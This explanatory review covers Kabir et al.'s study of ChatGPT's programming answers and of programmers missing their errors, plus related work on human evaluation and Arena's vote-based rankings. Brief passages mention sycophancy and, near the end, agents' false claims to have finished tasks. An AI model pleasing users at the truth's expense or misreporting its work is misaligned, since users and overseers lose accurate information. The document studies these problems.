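# Kabir et al. (2023): when programmers prefer wrong but well-written ChatGPT answers

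## How the study graded ChatGPT's answers

*Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), a Purdue study, tested how well OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT answers programmers' questions and how well programmers can tell its good answers from its bad ones. The researchers asked it 517 real questions, found errors in 52% of its answers, and judged 77% of them too wordy. When 12 programmers compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, they chose the human answer about two times in three. But most of the ChatGPT answers they chose were wrong, and they missed wrong answers 39% of the time.

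Four researchers at Purdue University posted the paper as a preprint in August 2023. They published it in May 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, under a new title, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* The first abstract reported that participants preferred ChatGPT in 39.34% of comparisons, but the revised text gives 34.82% for that share and 39.34% for the rate of missed errors.

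The questions came from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers post and answer questions. The person who asked can mark the reply that solved the problem as the accepted answer. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people were soon pasting its output into Stack Overflow by the thousand. The site banned the practice six days after the release, as Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) recount in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* The moderators complained in a notice, which Willison (2022) reproduced on his blog, that the answers were often incorrect but "typically look like they might be good". Only someone who knew the subject and read closely could spot a bad one, and the site's volunteers could not keep up. The ban still stands, and under Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) it covers all generative AI, even when a person uses it only to reword an answer.

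The moderators' difficulty also matters to people who build language models. In human evaluation, people rate a model's answers or choose between them to measure the model's quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, predicts people will rate highly. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Kabir and colleagues wrote about programmers and did not discuss RLHF or sycophancy, but they measured how often plausible answers were wrong.

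### From question to verdict

Kabir and colleagues took their questions from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow's database and kept only those with an accepted answer, so that they could check each ChatGPT answer against a human one. They balanced the sample by popularity, age and type. The most popular questions averaged about 28,750 views and the least popular about 42. "Old" questions were posted before ChatGPT's release and "new" ones after it. The sample had similar numbers of conceptual questions, how-to questions and requests for help with a bug.

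Two of the researchers pasted each question's title, text and tags into the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and saved the first reply. They asked no follow-up questions, although a programmer at work could have challenged the reply. They also submitted each prompt only once, although the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

Kabir et al. checked each ChatGPT answer sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer and against documentation, tutorials and blog posts, and labelled whatever was wrong, superfluous or missing. They did not automatically count a difference from the accepted answer as an error, since a bug often has several fixes. About 78% of ChatGPT's answers differed from the human answer in some way, and almost half of the correct debugging answers reached the same output in a different way.

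Labels of this kind leave room for opinion. So the two graders first labelled the same 20 answers independently and calculated Fleiss's kappa, which measures how far graders agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the graders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. The first result was 0.45, which the researchers thought was too low to continue. They discussed the conflicts, merged some labels, redefined others, and tried again. Kappa rose to 0.79 on ten of the same answers. After they had cut the list from 24 labels to 19, it reached 0.83 on 20 new answers. The two graders then split the remaining answers. The labelling took about 216 person-hours. A kappa of 0.83 is good, but it comes from only 20 answers, and most of the 517 answers had only one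 grader, who knew that ChatGPT had written them.

A single error of fact, concept, code or terminology anywhere in an answer made the whole answer incorrect. This is a strict rule, and it gets stricter as answers get longer. Suppose that an answer makes fourteen statements, each with a 95% chance of being right independently of the others. It will be free of error only 49% of the time. Real errors cluster, so this is an illustration and no model of the data, but it shows why 52% does not mean that half of the answers were useless. The authors themselves remark that some incorrect answers were wrong for the most part while others had only a few bad lines. They did not publish a breakdown by severity. (The preprint's counts, 248 correct and 259 incorrect, add up to only 507. The second figure should presumably be 269, which is 52% of 517.)

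The larger gap is that the study didn't grade the human answers by the same rules. It used the accepted answers as a standard, and that standard is flawed. *Can ChatGPT replace StackOverflow?* (2023) cites earlier work that found misused programming interfaces (the commands through which a program calls on other software) in 31% of the code examples in Stack Overflow answers. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), people with jobs in information technology chose the best answer from the text alone, and their choice matched Stack Overflow's own "best answer" 66% of the time. Kabir and colleagues also used documentation, which guards against some of these flaws, but there is still no human figure to compare with the 52%.

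### What was wrong with the answers

The most common errors were conceptual, meaning that the answer did not address the problem in the question. They appeared in 54% of the incorrect answers, compared with 36% for factual errors, 28% for errors in code and 12% for wrong terminology. The percentages overlap because one answer could have several kinds of error. One question was about a file-upload field that did not appear on a web page. The human answer added an identifier to the field in the page's code. ChatGPT's answer discussed file paths, ways of finding a file on one's computer and browser security rules, which relate to uploading files but did not address the missing field.

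Among the code errors, 48% were faulty logic, 39% were wrong or invented library functions, and only 2% were syntax errors. A compiler catches syntax errors but not faulty logic, so programmers can't rely on it to find many of these mistakes.

ChatGPT's answers were incorrect for 45% of the most viewed questions, 54% of the middle group and 58% of the least viewed. They were incorrect for 47% of old questions and 58% of new ones. Both differences were statistically significant; the small differences between question types were not. Kabir and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did better on subjects that its training data covered more fully, and later work fits this. Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code Snippets*, had two models from 2024 answer Stack Overflow questions about Java projects, with AI graders scoring the answers from 1 to 10. On questions newer than the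 models' training data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from 6.59 to 5.44 and GPT-4o's from 6.97 to 5.97. Some answers to the older questions reproduced the accepted answer almost word for word. The Purdue study separated old from new questions less precisely, using ChatGPT's release as the cutoff. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, more than a year before that release, so many "old" questions may also have been new to the model.

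Of the 77% of answers that were too wordy, nearly half repeated themselves or the question, a third added unnecessary background, and about a fifth included irrelevant material. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 214 for the human answers. This difference in length may not be general, because in Xu and colleagues' sample of better-rated questions, the human answers were on average nearly twice as long as ChatGPT's.

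Kabir et al. also compared the wording of ChatGPT's and human answers to another 2,000 questions, using a program that counts words from psychological word lists. ChatGPT's answers scored 21% higher on analytical language and 13% higher on language that conveys confidence, and they expressed 34% less negative emotion. The researchers noticed many phrases such as "this will certainly fix it" in ChatGPT's answers, while human answers more often warned of side effects. They did not grade these answers for correctness, so the counts cannot show whether ChatGPT's wrong answers sounded less sure than its right ones.

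### The program that would not stop

An example in the paper's appendix puts the manner and the error side by side. A beginner had written a program in the language C++ that holds ten numbers in an array, at positions 0 to 9. It asks the user for a position and a value, stores the value there, and starts again. If the position lies outside the array, the program should print a message and end. Instead it crashed. Two tests govern what happens, with `||` meaning "or":

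- `if (i>=0||i<10)` the program stores the value at position `i`.
- `if (i<0||i>=10)` the program prints "Index out of range" and ends.

The first test is always true, because every whole number is either at least 0 or less than 10. If the user types 15, the program writes past the end of the array and changes whatever is in memory there. The second test is correct, but it runs only after that write. The human answer changes "or" to "and" in the first test, giving `i>=0 && i<10`. Now 15 fails that test, so the program stores nothing, and the second test ends it as the beginner intended.

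ChatGPT's answer attributes the fault to the second test. The answer wrongly states that this test always succeeds, but neither half is true for position 4. It also states that both halves are true for position 10, but 10 is not less than 0. The answer then changes "or" to "and" in the wrong place, giving `i<0 && i>=10`. No number is both below 0 and at least 10, so the program no longer has a way to end, and the stray write that caused the crash is still there. The answer also explains that the second test will now run only when `i` is both, "which is not possible".

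A hurried reader could easily accept this answer. Confusing "and" with "or" is a common beginner's mistake, and the answer makes the same edit as the human one, but a few lines too late. It is also organized like a good answer, with a diagnosis, a boundary case, the corrected code and an explanation of the correction. The edited program still compiles. To catch the error, a reader has to work a number through both tests by hand, or run the program and enter an invalid position. The sentence that reveals the error comes last, in the same even tone as the rest.

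### Other counts, in 2023 and since

Unlike the Purdue study, Xu and colleagues had human answers assessed in the same way as ChatGPT's. Seven people with at least two years' experience in the relevant language rated answers to 40 questions about Python and Java, again with GPT-3.5 as the model. They reported factual errors in 27% of ChatGPT's answers and 2% of the human ones. They also judged that ChatGPT fully addressed 52% of the questions, against 84% for the humans. This 52% isn't comparable to the Purdue study's 52%, which is the share of incorrect answers, because an answer can be free of error and still not fully address the question. The rates of factual error are more comparable. In the Purdue study, factual errors affected 36% of the incorrect answers, or roughly 19% of all answers, which is somewhat below Xu and colleagues' 27%. The smaller study's error counts depend on what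 its raters noticed, which is a relevant weakness when the subject is programmers preferring wrong answers.

Kabir and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which was already on sale when they posted their preprint, on 21 questions picked at random from those GPT-3.5 had got wrong. GPT-4 answered 6 correctly and 15 incorrectly, making much the same kinds of errors. This doesn't give an overall error rate for GPT-4, because the test left out every question GPT-3.5 had got right. If GPT-4 had answered all of those correctly, its error rate over the whole set would have been about 37%, but that estimate is rough because it rests on only 21 questions.

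The nearest thing to a current figure comes from *Between the Commits* (Leith, September 2026), which examined the replies that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gave its user while writing a 21,000-line program over several weeks. AI models split 678 replies into separate statements and checked about 3,900 of the most prominent ones against the code, its tests and later events. A human rechecked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with at least 93% in every category. Between 21.6% and 23.0% of the replies contained at least one inaccuracy, depending on which AI model graded them. Including proposals for changing the code raised the figure to 29.5%. Simple facts were right about 94% of the time and diagnoses of a fault about 89%.

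Some of these errors resemble the do-while answer. When the user could not find a file, Claude said it was in Claude's separate workspace. Moments later, Claude ran the same command there and got the same "file not found" message, because the file had never existed.

Other recent tests give very different numbers. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) put questions from real code reviews to 20 models and found false statements in 58.3% of responses on average. *CodeSimpleQA* (2025) tested models on short factual questions about computing, and GPT-5 scored 67.2 on average, compared with 50.7 for GPT-4o. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) looked at generated code and found that even the largest models frequently make simple mistakes.

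Models have improved a great deal, but comparing 52% in 2023 with 22% in 2026 doesn't show by how much, because the two studies tested and graded them differently. In the Purdue study, ChatGPT had one attempt at a stranger's question and could not run any code. Leith's Claude worked for weeks on a single project with access to the code and its tests. The Purdue graders read every sentence, while Leith's graders sampled conclusions and summaries, so Claude's complete replies may contain more errors than the 22% rate suggests. The 58.3% reported by Mohammed and colleagues is an average across strong and weak models on a different kind of question.

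A proper comparison with a current model would give it the same 517 questions and grade its replies with the same 19 labels. Even that would overstate the newer model's ability, because the questions and their accepted answers have been public since early 2023 at the latest. Alebachew and colleagues got near-verbatim replies to questions whose answers were probably in the model's training data.

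## What twelve programmers preferred and which errors they missed

Kabir and colleagues recruited 12 people by word of mouth to find out whether programmers notice errors like these. Seven were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one was a software engineer in industry. Eight described themselves as proficient programmers, three as competent and one as a beginner. Nine used Stack Overflow very often or all the time. The group was less familiar with ChatGPT, and four had never used it.

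The researchers randomly picked eight questions from those they had already graded, five that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and three that it had answered correctly. Three were about JavaScript, two about the web languages HTML and CSS, and one each about C++, PHP and Python. Each question had its own page in an online survey, which showed ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer in random order, without labels and in matching fonts. Participants rated both answers from 1 to 5 for correctness, comprehensiveness, conciseness and usefulness. Then they chose the one they preferred, guessed which one a machine had written, marked one answer or neither as incorrect, and rated their confidence.

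The participants could search the web, read documentation and run code, but the researchers watched to make sure nobody used Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Everyone had 20 minutes and used all of it. Nobody had to finish, and participants could skip questions on topics they didn't know. Together they rated 56 pairs of answers, an average of between four and five each. This left a little over four minutes per pair to read a question and two answers, check them, and respond to 13 items.

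In an interview of about ten minutes after the survey, a researcher went through the responses with the participant and asked why they had preferred one answer, how they had tried to tell ChatGPT's answer from the human one, and why they had missed errors.

### Right on average, often wrong on single answers

Participants preferred the human answer 65.18% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.82%. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77.27% were incorrect. Participants failed to identify incorrect answers 39.34% of the time.

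Their average ratings favoured the human answers on every quality except comprehensiveness:

| Quality (1 to 5) | Human answers | ChatGPT's answers | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 | Yes |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 | Yes |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 | No |

As a group, then, the participants knew which source was more reliable. They could still have misjudged many individual answers, because an average can be right even when a large minority of the judgements behind it are wrong. If one person rates a bad answer 5 and two others rate it 2, the mean is only 3. But a programmer who asks a chatbot for help usually has only their own judgement of a single answer to rely on.

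The 39% could be too low or too high as an estimate for ordinary use. It could be too low because the survey made errors easier to find than they would be at work. The survey asked directly whether one of the answers was incorrect and showed an accepted human answer on the same page. Four participants said they looked for errors by comparing the two. Participants could also identify the incorrect answer without finding the actual mistake, and with three options, a blind guess would succeed a third of the time. The estimate could be too high because programmers at work can take more than four minutes, and if they paste a bad fix into their own project, they may soon see it fail.

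### The misquoted 39.34%

The preprint's abstract and introduction mistakenly give 39%, the rate at which programmers missed errors, as the rate at which they preferred ChatGPT's answers. The results section reports both rates correctly. Some press reports repeated the mistake. ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions* used the abstract's figure, and Business Insider rounded it up to "a startling 40% of the time", though it noted that only 12 programmers had taken part. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), an interview study, correctly cites 39% as the rate of missed errors.

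The mistake inflates the preference rate by less than five percentage points. It also confuses preferring an answer with overlooking its errors, although people can prefer an answer they know is flawed or overlook an error in one they reject.

### Is 77% more than chance?

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were incorrect. But the researchers had chosen five questions with incorrect ChatGPT answers and three with correct ones, so a participant who ignored correctness would have picked an incorrect answer in about 62.5% of their ChatGPT choices. Only the difference of about 14.5 percentage points needs explaining.

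Suppose that participants rated all eight questions equally often. Then ChatGPT was wrong in 62.5% of the pairs and right in 37.5%, and the published percentages give the following:

- Participants chose an incorrect ChatGPT answer in 0.3482 × 0.7727 = 26.9% of all pairs. Dividing by 0.625 shows that they chose ChatGPT in 43% of the pairs where it was wrong.
- They chose a correct ChatGPT answer in 0.3482 × 0.2273 = 7.9% of all pairs. Dividing by 0.375 shows that they chose ChatGPT in 21% of the pairs where it was right.

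On this assumption, participants were twice as likely to choose ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong, which would be worse than ignoring correctness altogether. The human answers to those three questions may have been unusually good, so the result would not necessarily mean that errors attract people.

The assumption is doubtful, however. All participants saw the questions in the same order and most ran out of time, so the early questions probably got more ratings than the late ones. The paper does not report how many ratings each question received. If everyone had rated only the first five questions, the result would depend heavily on how many of those five ChatGPT had got wrong:

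| Share of rated pairs in which ChatGPT was wrong | Chose ChatGPT where it was wrong | Chose ChatGPT where it was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (three of five questions) | 45% | 20% |
| 62.5% (five of eight questions) | 43% | 21% |
| 77.27% | 35% | 35% |
| 80% (four of five questions) | 34% | 40% |

Swapping one question for another is enough to reverse the finding, and this would not take an unlikely order of questions. If the order was random, there was a 27% chance that ChatGPT had answered exactly four of the first five incorrectly.

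The published percentages are not enough to recover the raw counts. The 34.82% preference rate would be 19.5 of the 56 choices, which is not a whole number. The simplest fraction that gives 77.27%, the share of preferred ChatGPT answers that were wrong, is 17 out of 22, but 22 choices out of 56 would be a preference rate of 39.29%. No fraction with a denominator of 60 or less rounds to the missed-error rate of 39.34%, and there were only 56 pairs. The researchers may have averaged each participant's own percentage or counted some responses in another way.

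Even if 17 out of 22 is the true count, chance could explain it. With a 62.5% base rate of incorrect answers, and treating the choices as independent, people who ignored correctness would pick at least 17 incorrect answers out of 22 about 11% of the time. So the study is weak evidence that programmers are drawn to wrong answers, but better evidence that when these participants chose ChatGPT's answer, their choice was a poor sign that the answer was correct.

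Some of those choices may also have been reasonable. The study graded an answer as incorrect if it contained any error, so a participant could sensibly prefer a long answer with one bad sentence to a terse human one. How often that happened depends on how serious the errors were in five particular answers.

### What the participants said

Ten of the 12 said correctness was a main reason for their preferences. Eight mentioned qualities such as conciseness and comprehensiveness, six mentioned how insightful and informative the answer was, and five mentioned its format and look. Of the six who mentioned language style, four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-organized prose and two liked the casual tone of Stack Overflow. One participant said of an answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

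Ten participants checked answers by reading them for flaws in the logic, and seven looked up unfamiliar terms or read documentation. Seven said they had believed answers whose errors they missed because ChatGPT's explanations were logical and insightful and its solutions were comprehensive and readable. Two said they had trusted the answers because they resembled human ones.

Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise for missing errors. Kabir and colleagues compared missed errors with participants' ratings of their own knowledge of each topic and found no significant link. Expertise may still help, since a study this small could easily miss a real effect. Participants could skip topics they didn't know, so the study probably had few ratings from people who knew little about a topic. Self-ratings may also be inaccurate.

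The researchers noticed that participants caught only obvious errors. When checking an answer required documentation or a programming tool, they often missed the error or underestimated how serious it was. Two of the 12 participants marked an answer with an obvious error as correct and preferred it.

### Did the writing cause the mistakes?

Kabir and colleagues concluded from the interviews that polite language, a textbook style and comprehensiveness make wrong answers seem correct. This is plausible, but the study was not designed to test it. Each ChatGPT answer differed from its human counterpart in style, length, content and correctness at once. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would have needed at least two versions of the same wrong answer, one polished and one plain. The next section discusses experiments that vary explanations in this way.

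The interviews can't fill this gap, because people often don't know why they made a choice, and these participants were explaining their mistakes after learning of them. It is also easier to tell a researcher "It was very well explained" than "I didn't read it carefully". One researcher coded all 12 transcripts, so no second person interpreted what the participants meant.

The ratings give only limited support to the explanation that comprehensiveness set ChatGPT's answers apart. The difference in rated comprehensiveness was 0.09 points on a five-point scale and was not significant. Averages over all the answers could still hide an effect in the few that misled people. It would be more informative to compare the ratings for errors that participants missed with the ratings for errors they caught.

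The researchers hid the source of each answer to prevent bias for or against AI, but participants correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 80.75% of the time and were wrong 14.25% of the time. Ten relied on how formal or casual the language was, seven on length, and five on tips that only an experienced person would give. Their opinion of ChatGPT could therefore have affected both their ratings and their preferences.

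Guessing which answer came from ChatGPT could have biased the results in either direction. Someone who distrusted ChatGPT might have marked its answer as incorrect without finding the error, which would make the missed-error rate look lower than it should. Someone impressed by ChatGPT might have accepted an incorrect answer, which would raise the rate. Some of the guesses may also have come from the errors themselves, since five participants said that strange or impossible mistakes revealed which answer was ChatGPT's. In those cases, the participant found the error before identifying the source, so hiding the source had worked until then.

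### Twelve people and eight questions

The preprint acknowledges that 12 is a small sample but replies that each participant supplied about five data points, 56 in total, which "reduces the threat". That is true to a degree. If the 56 choices were independent, the margin of error around the 34.82% preference rate would be about 12 percentage points in each direction. But one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Someone who likes tidy prose will like it on every page. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

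effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of choices, m is the average number per person and ρ is the correlation between choices by the same person. With 56 choices, 4.67 per person and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the effective sample is about 32 and the margin of error grows to about 16 points.

The small number of answers is a larger problem, which the reply does not address. The study's findings on missed errors come from only five incorrect ChatGPT answers, out of more than 250 that the researchers had identified. The missed-error rate would be high if two of the five contained subtle mistakes, and low if all five contained blatant ones. Recruiting a hundred more programmers to read the same eight questions would not fix this. A better design would have given different participants different questions, so that the same 56 comparisons covered many more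 answers.

Kabir et al. respond to concerns about bias by saying that they hid the source of each answer and matched the formatting, but participants still identified the ChatGPT answer 80.75% of the time, which largely undercuts this defense. They also argue that the results generalize because the participants varied in programming expertise, but the range was narrow, with 11 students and one working engineer. A similar problem arises when *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* applies the 39% rate of missed errors to its own interviewees, whose programming experience is hard to compare with that of the Purdue participants. Most of those interviewees were confident that they could check AI-written code, although the paper describes their methods as imperfect.

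### Showing how unsure the model is

In 2023 ChatGPT's interface had a one-line warning that it might produce inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts". Kabir and colleagues thought this too general to be useful and proposed showing the level of incorrectness and uncertainty for each answer. They hoped to build on research suggesting that a language model's internal state can be used to detect when a statement it produces is false. The published version is more cautious. It cites two studies that found showing a confidence level is not enough to help programmers understand the risks in generated code, and calls for better ways to communicate uncertainty.

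The proposal needs a score that separates wrong answers from right ones, which remains difficult to produce. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tests a method that combines three signals: the model's uncertainty about individual tokens, whether its outlines of the algorithm agree with each other, and whether the programs it generates behave alike. Across five models, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best method developed for ordinary text. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.776, the method still ranks about 22% of such pairs in the wrong order. It also applies to code, whereas the most common errors in the Purdue sample were conceptual, and an answer that solves the wrong problem may contain working code.

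A single score for a whole answer also doesn't show the programmer where the error is. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) aims to point programmers to the parts of the code most likely to need changes. The researchers collected incorrect programs and the smallest fixes for each, and compared ways of assigning a confidence level to each line or token. This would help with errors like the one in the do-while answer, where a misplaced "and" made an otherwise tidy explanation wrong, if the model was less confident about that line than about the rest.

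Users might not welcome such markings, though. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), a study of attitudes to ChatGPT's falsehoods, participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted not knowing something. But their choices often favoured looks or convenience. The paper compares them to people who say they prefer healthy food and then eat junk food.

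Ten of the Purdue participants stressed the need to verify ChatGPT's answers before using them, and participants suggested adding links to official documentation and a way to run the generated code on the spot. Kabir and colleagues recommended that employers review and test AI-assisted code more strictly and train developers to check AI answers, and that teachers give beginners several faulty ChatGPT programs to practise finding errors. They also warned against solutions that depend on users writing better prompts, because these shift responsibility for a model's errors onto its users.

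Links and a run button would make checking quicker, but the programmer would still have to know what to check. The faulty do-while program runs normally for every position from 0 to 9, so a beginner who tried it with a few sensible numbers would see nothing wrong.

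## Whether human ratings can measure correctness

Another study from 2023 also had programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with Stack Overflow's, and its participants preferred ChatGPT's. Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, gave 30 Java developers ten pairs of answers each without naming the sources. The developers chose ChatGPT's answer in 203 of 300 comparisons, or 68%, against 35% in the Purdue study. The researchers also compared the answers to 130 questions themselves and judged ChatGPT's better on 97. (The first author, Md Mahir Asef Kabir of Virginia Tech, is not the Samia Kabir who led the Purdue study.)

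Both studies used GPT-3.5, but the Virginia Tech questions were probably easier for it. They came from Stack Overflow threads that programmers had linked to in Java files on GitHub, and such threads are likely to cover common problems with well-known solutions. All the threads also predate the model's training cutoff, so its training data may have included the answers. Of the 130 questions, 102 asked for code to do some task and only four asked for help with a bug.

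Easier questions can't explain the whole difference, since the Purdue graders found errors in 45% of ChatGPT's answers to even the most viewed questions. The Purdue graders looked for any error, while the Virginia Tech researchers compared answers on relevance, readability, comprehensiveness, informativeness and reusability, and reported that none was "fundamentally wrong". The Virginia Tech researchers did not grade every answer for errors, so nobody knows how many of the 203 choices were for incorrect answers.

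They did ask the developers whether each answer was correct:

| Source of the answer | Correct | Unsure | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 231 | 40 | 29 |
| Stack Overflow | 206 | 69 | 25 |

The developers called fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's answers incorrect. The answers may have been that good, or the developers may have missed many errors. Twenty of the 30 had only one or two years' experience with Java, and they spent three or four minutes on each pair, about as long as the Purdue participants. The largest difference in the table is that the developers were unsure about Stack Overflow's answers far more often than ChatGPT's, though they called slightly fewer of Stack Overflow's incorrect. Kabir, Hassan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's answers may have been easier to assess because they were more readable or informative.

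Preference correlated at only 0.26 with the developers' own ratings of ChatGPT's correctness, compared with 0.70 for readability and 0.73 for informativeness. The paper's conclusion that correctness did not drive the choices goes a little too far. When most answers get the same correctness rating, that rating can't explain much of the difference in preference. The correlations also aren't directly comparable, because the developers rated readability and informativeness by comparing the two answers, as they did for preference, but rated correctness one answer at a time.

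ChatGPT did worse when the researchers compared its code with a known solution. They asked it to make 48 changes to real Java files, and its code matched the logic of the developers' own changes in 22. Many of the mismatches involved project details missing from the request, so the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT's ordinary answers are wrong.

### Judging an assertion

To measure how well people recognize errors, researchers need material whose correctness they can establish independently. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, used assertions, which are lines of code that state a condition and raise an error if it is false. An assertion can check the result of a function, a piece of code that takes input and returns output. Some researchers hope that programmers can review short assertions instead of reading everything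 an AI model writes, but this works only if programmers can tell right assertions from wrong ones.

The experiment had 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten functions, with a description and an AI-written assertion for each, and judged whether the assertions were correct. They correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no lower when they were wrong. More experienced programmers did no better.

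The participants had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, because they accepted 74% of the former and only 51% of the latter. But their approval was a weak filter. They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin between the two possible verdicts. If half of a model's assertions were wrong, 41% of those accepted by reviewers with these success rates would still be wrong. If only 10% were wrong, their review would lower that share to about 7%.

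The largest gap was for a function called `common`, which takes two lists, `l1` and `l2`, and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion, in which `ret` stands for the function's result, was:

`assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`

This code goes through the first list, keeps each value that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the result, and sorts the values it kept. The assertion then requires the result to equal that list. The condition `ret.count(value) == 1` counts copies in the result, which has no duplicates, so it doesn't remove duplicates that come from the first list. For `l1 = [1, 1, 2]` and `l2 = [1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]`, and rejects the correct result.

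Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized it as incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct version judged it correct. The correct version requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted and free of duplicates. Even this version is incomplete, because it would accept an empty list for any inputs. In the study, an assertion was correct if it never rejected a correct result, and participants answered a separate question about completeness.

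`common` is an extreme case, and each assertion had only about 14 judges. For another function, `match_parens`, 82% caught the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one. Across all functions, participants took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud while judging 50 assertions. They made 11 wrong judgements, seven of which were among the 12 where they relied at least partly on intuition.

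Kaufman and Murali expected explanations to help, so they added AI-written comments to most of the assertions. The comments made no significant difference overall, even when they were accurate, but incomplete ones made judgements less accurate. One incomplete comment, for `common`, said that the result was sorted and contained elements from both lists, but left out that it had no duplicates. The odds of a right judgement with an incomplete comment were 0.58 times the odds with an exact one, though this effect only just reached statistical significance, so its size is uncertain. Confidence averaged 4.25 out of 5 with an incomplete comment and 3.99 with none.

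The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 also wrote some of the comments. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and perhaps different ones. The study did not measure how often newer models are wrong, but it gives a reason to doubt that readers will notice their mistakes.

### The effect of a longer explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the writing by giving different people different explanations of the same answer. The Purdue study could not isolate this effect. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice, on academic subjects and answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, or trivia, answered by a version of GPT-4o.

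In the main experiment, 179 of the participants saw nine types of explanation, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer. The data were 25 times as likely under the hypothesis that long explanations raise confidence more than short ones as under the hypothesis that length makes no difference.

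Longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is chance. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied how sure the model sounded without regard to whether it was right. But another group, who saw the models' ordinary explanations, still scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

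Steyvers and colleagues also selected the responses whose stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates were closer to the truth for these responses. But most participants knew little about the subjects and could not test an answer as a programmer can. They went along with the model 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions.

Other evidence suggests that false confidence isn't limited to long explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims using retrieved evidence, AI explanations or both. Their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong.

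### Rankings built on votes

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by people's preferences. A user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

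The strengths are the numbers that best fit all the votes. If users like long answers, a long-winded model gets a high strength whether or not its answers are any better. In August 2024 the site introduced a correction, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, call style control. It adds terms to the difference in strength for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages:

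strength of A − strength of B + (weight of length × difference in length) + similar terms for formatting

The calculation estimates the weights from the votes, along with the strengths. It measures the difference in length relative to the total length of the two answers, so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Suppose that two models are equally strong, that one writes answers three times as long, and that the weight of length is 0.5. The relative difference is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the exponent and gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. Style control attributes that advantage to length, so the two models get the same score. (The weight here is invented for illustration.)

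After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the features Li and colleagues measured.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons between two models. Arena found two more biases in these votes and added a term for each. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. In June, Arena launched a ranking for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. This ranking uses votes and other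 signals, such as retries and file downloads. In October, Arena added an "Alignment Index", which measures failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

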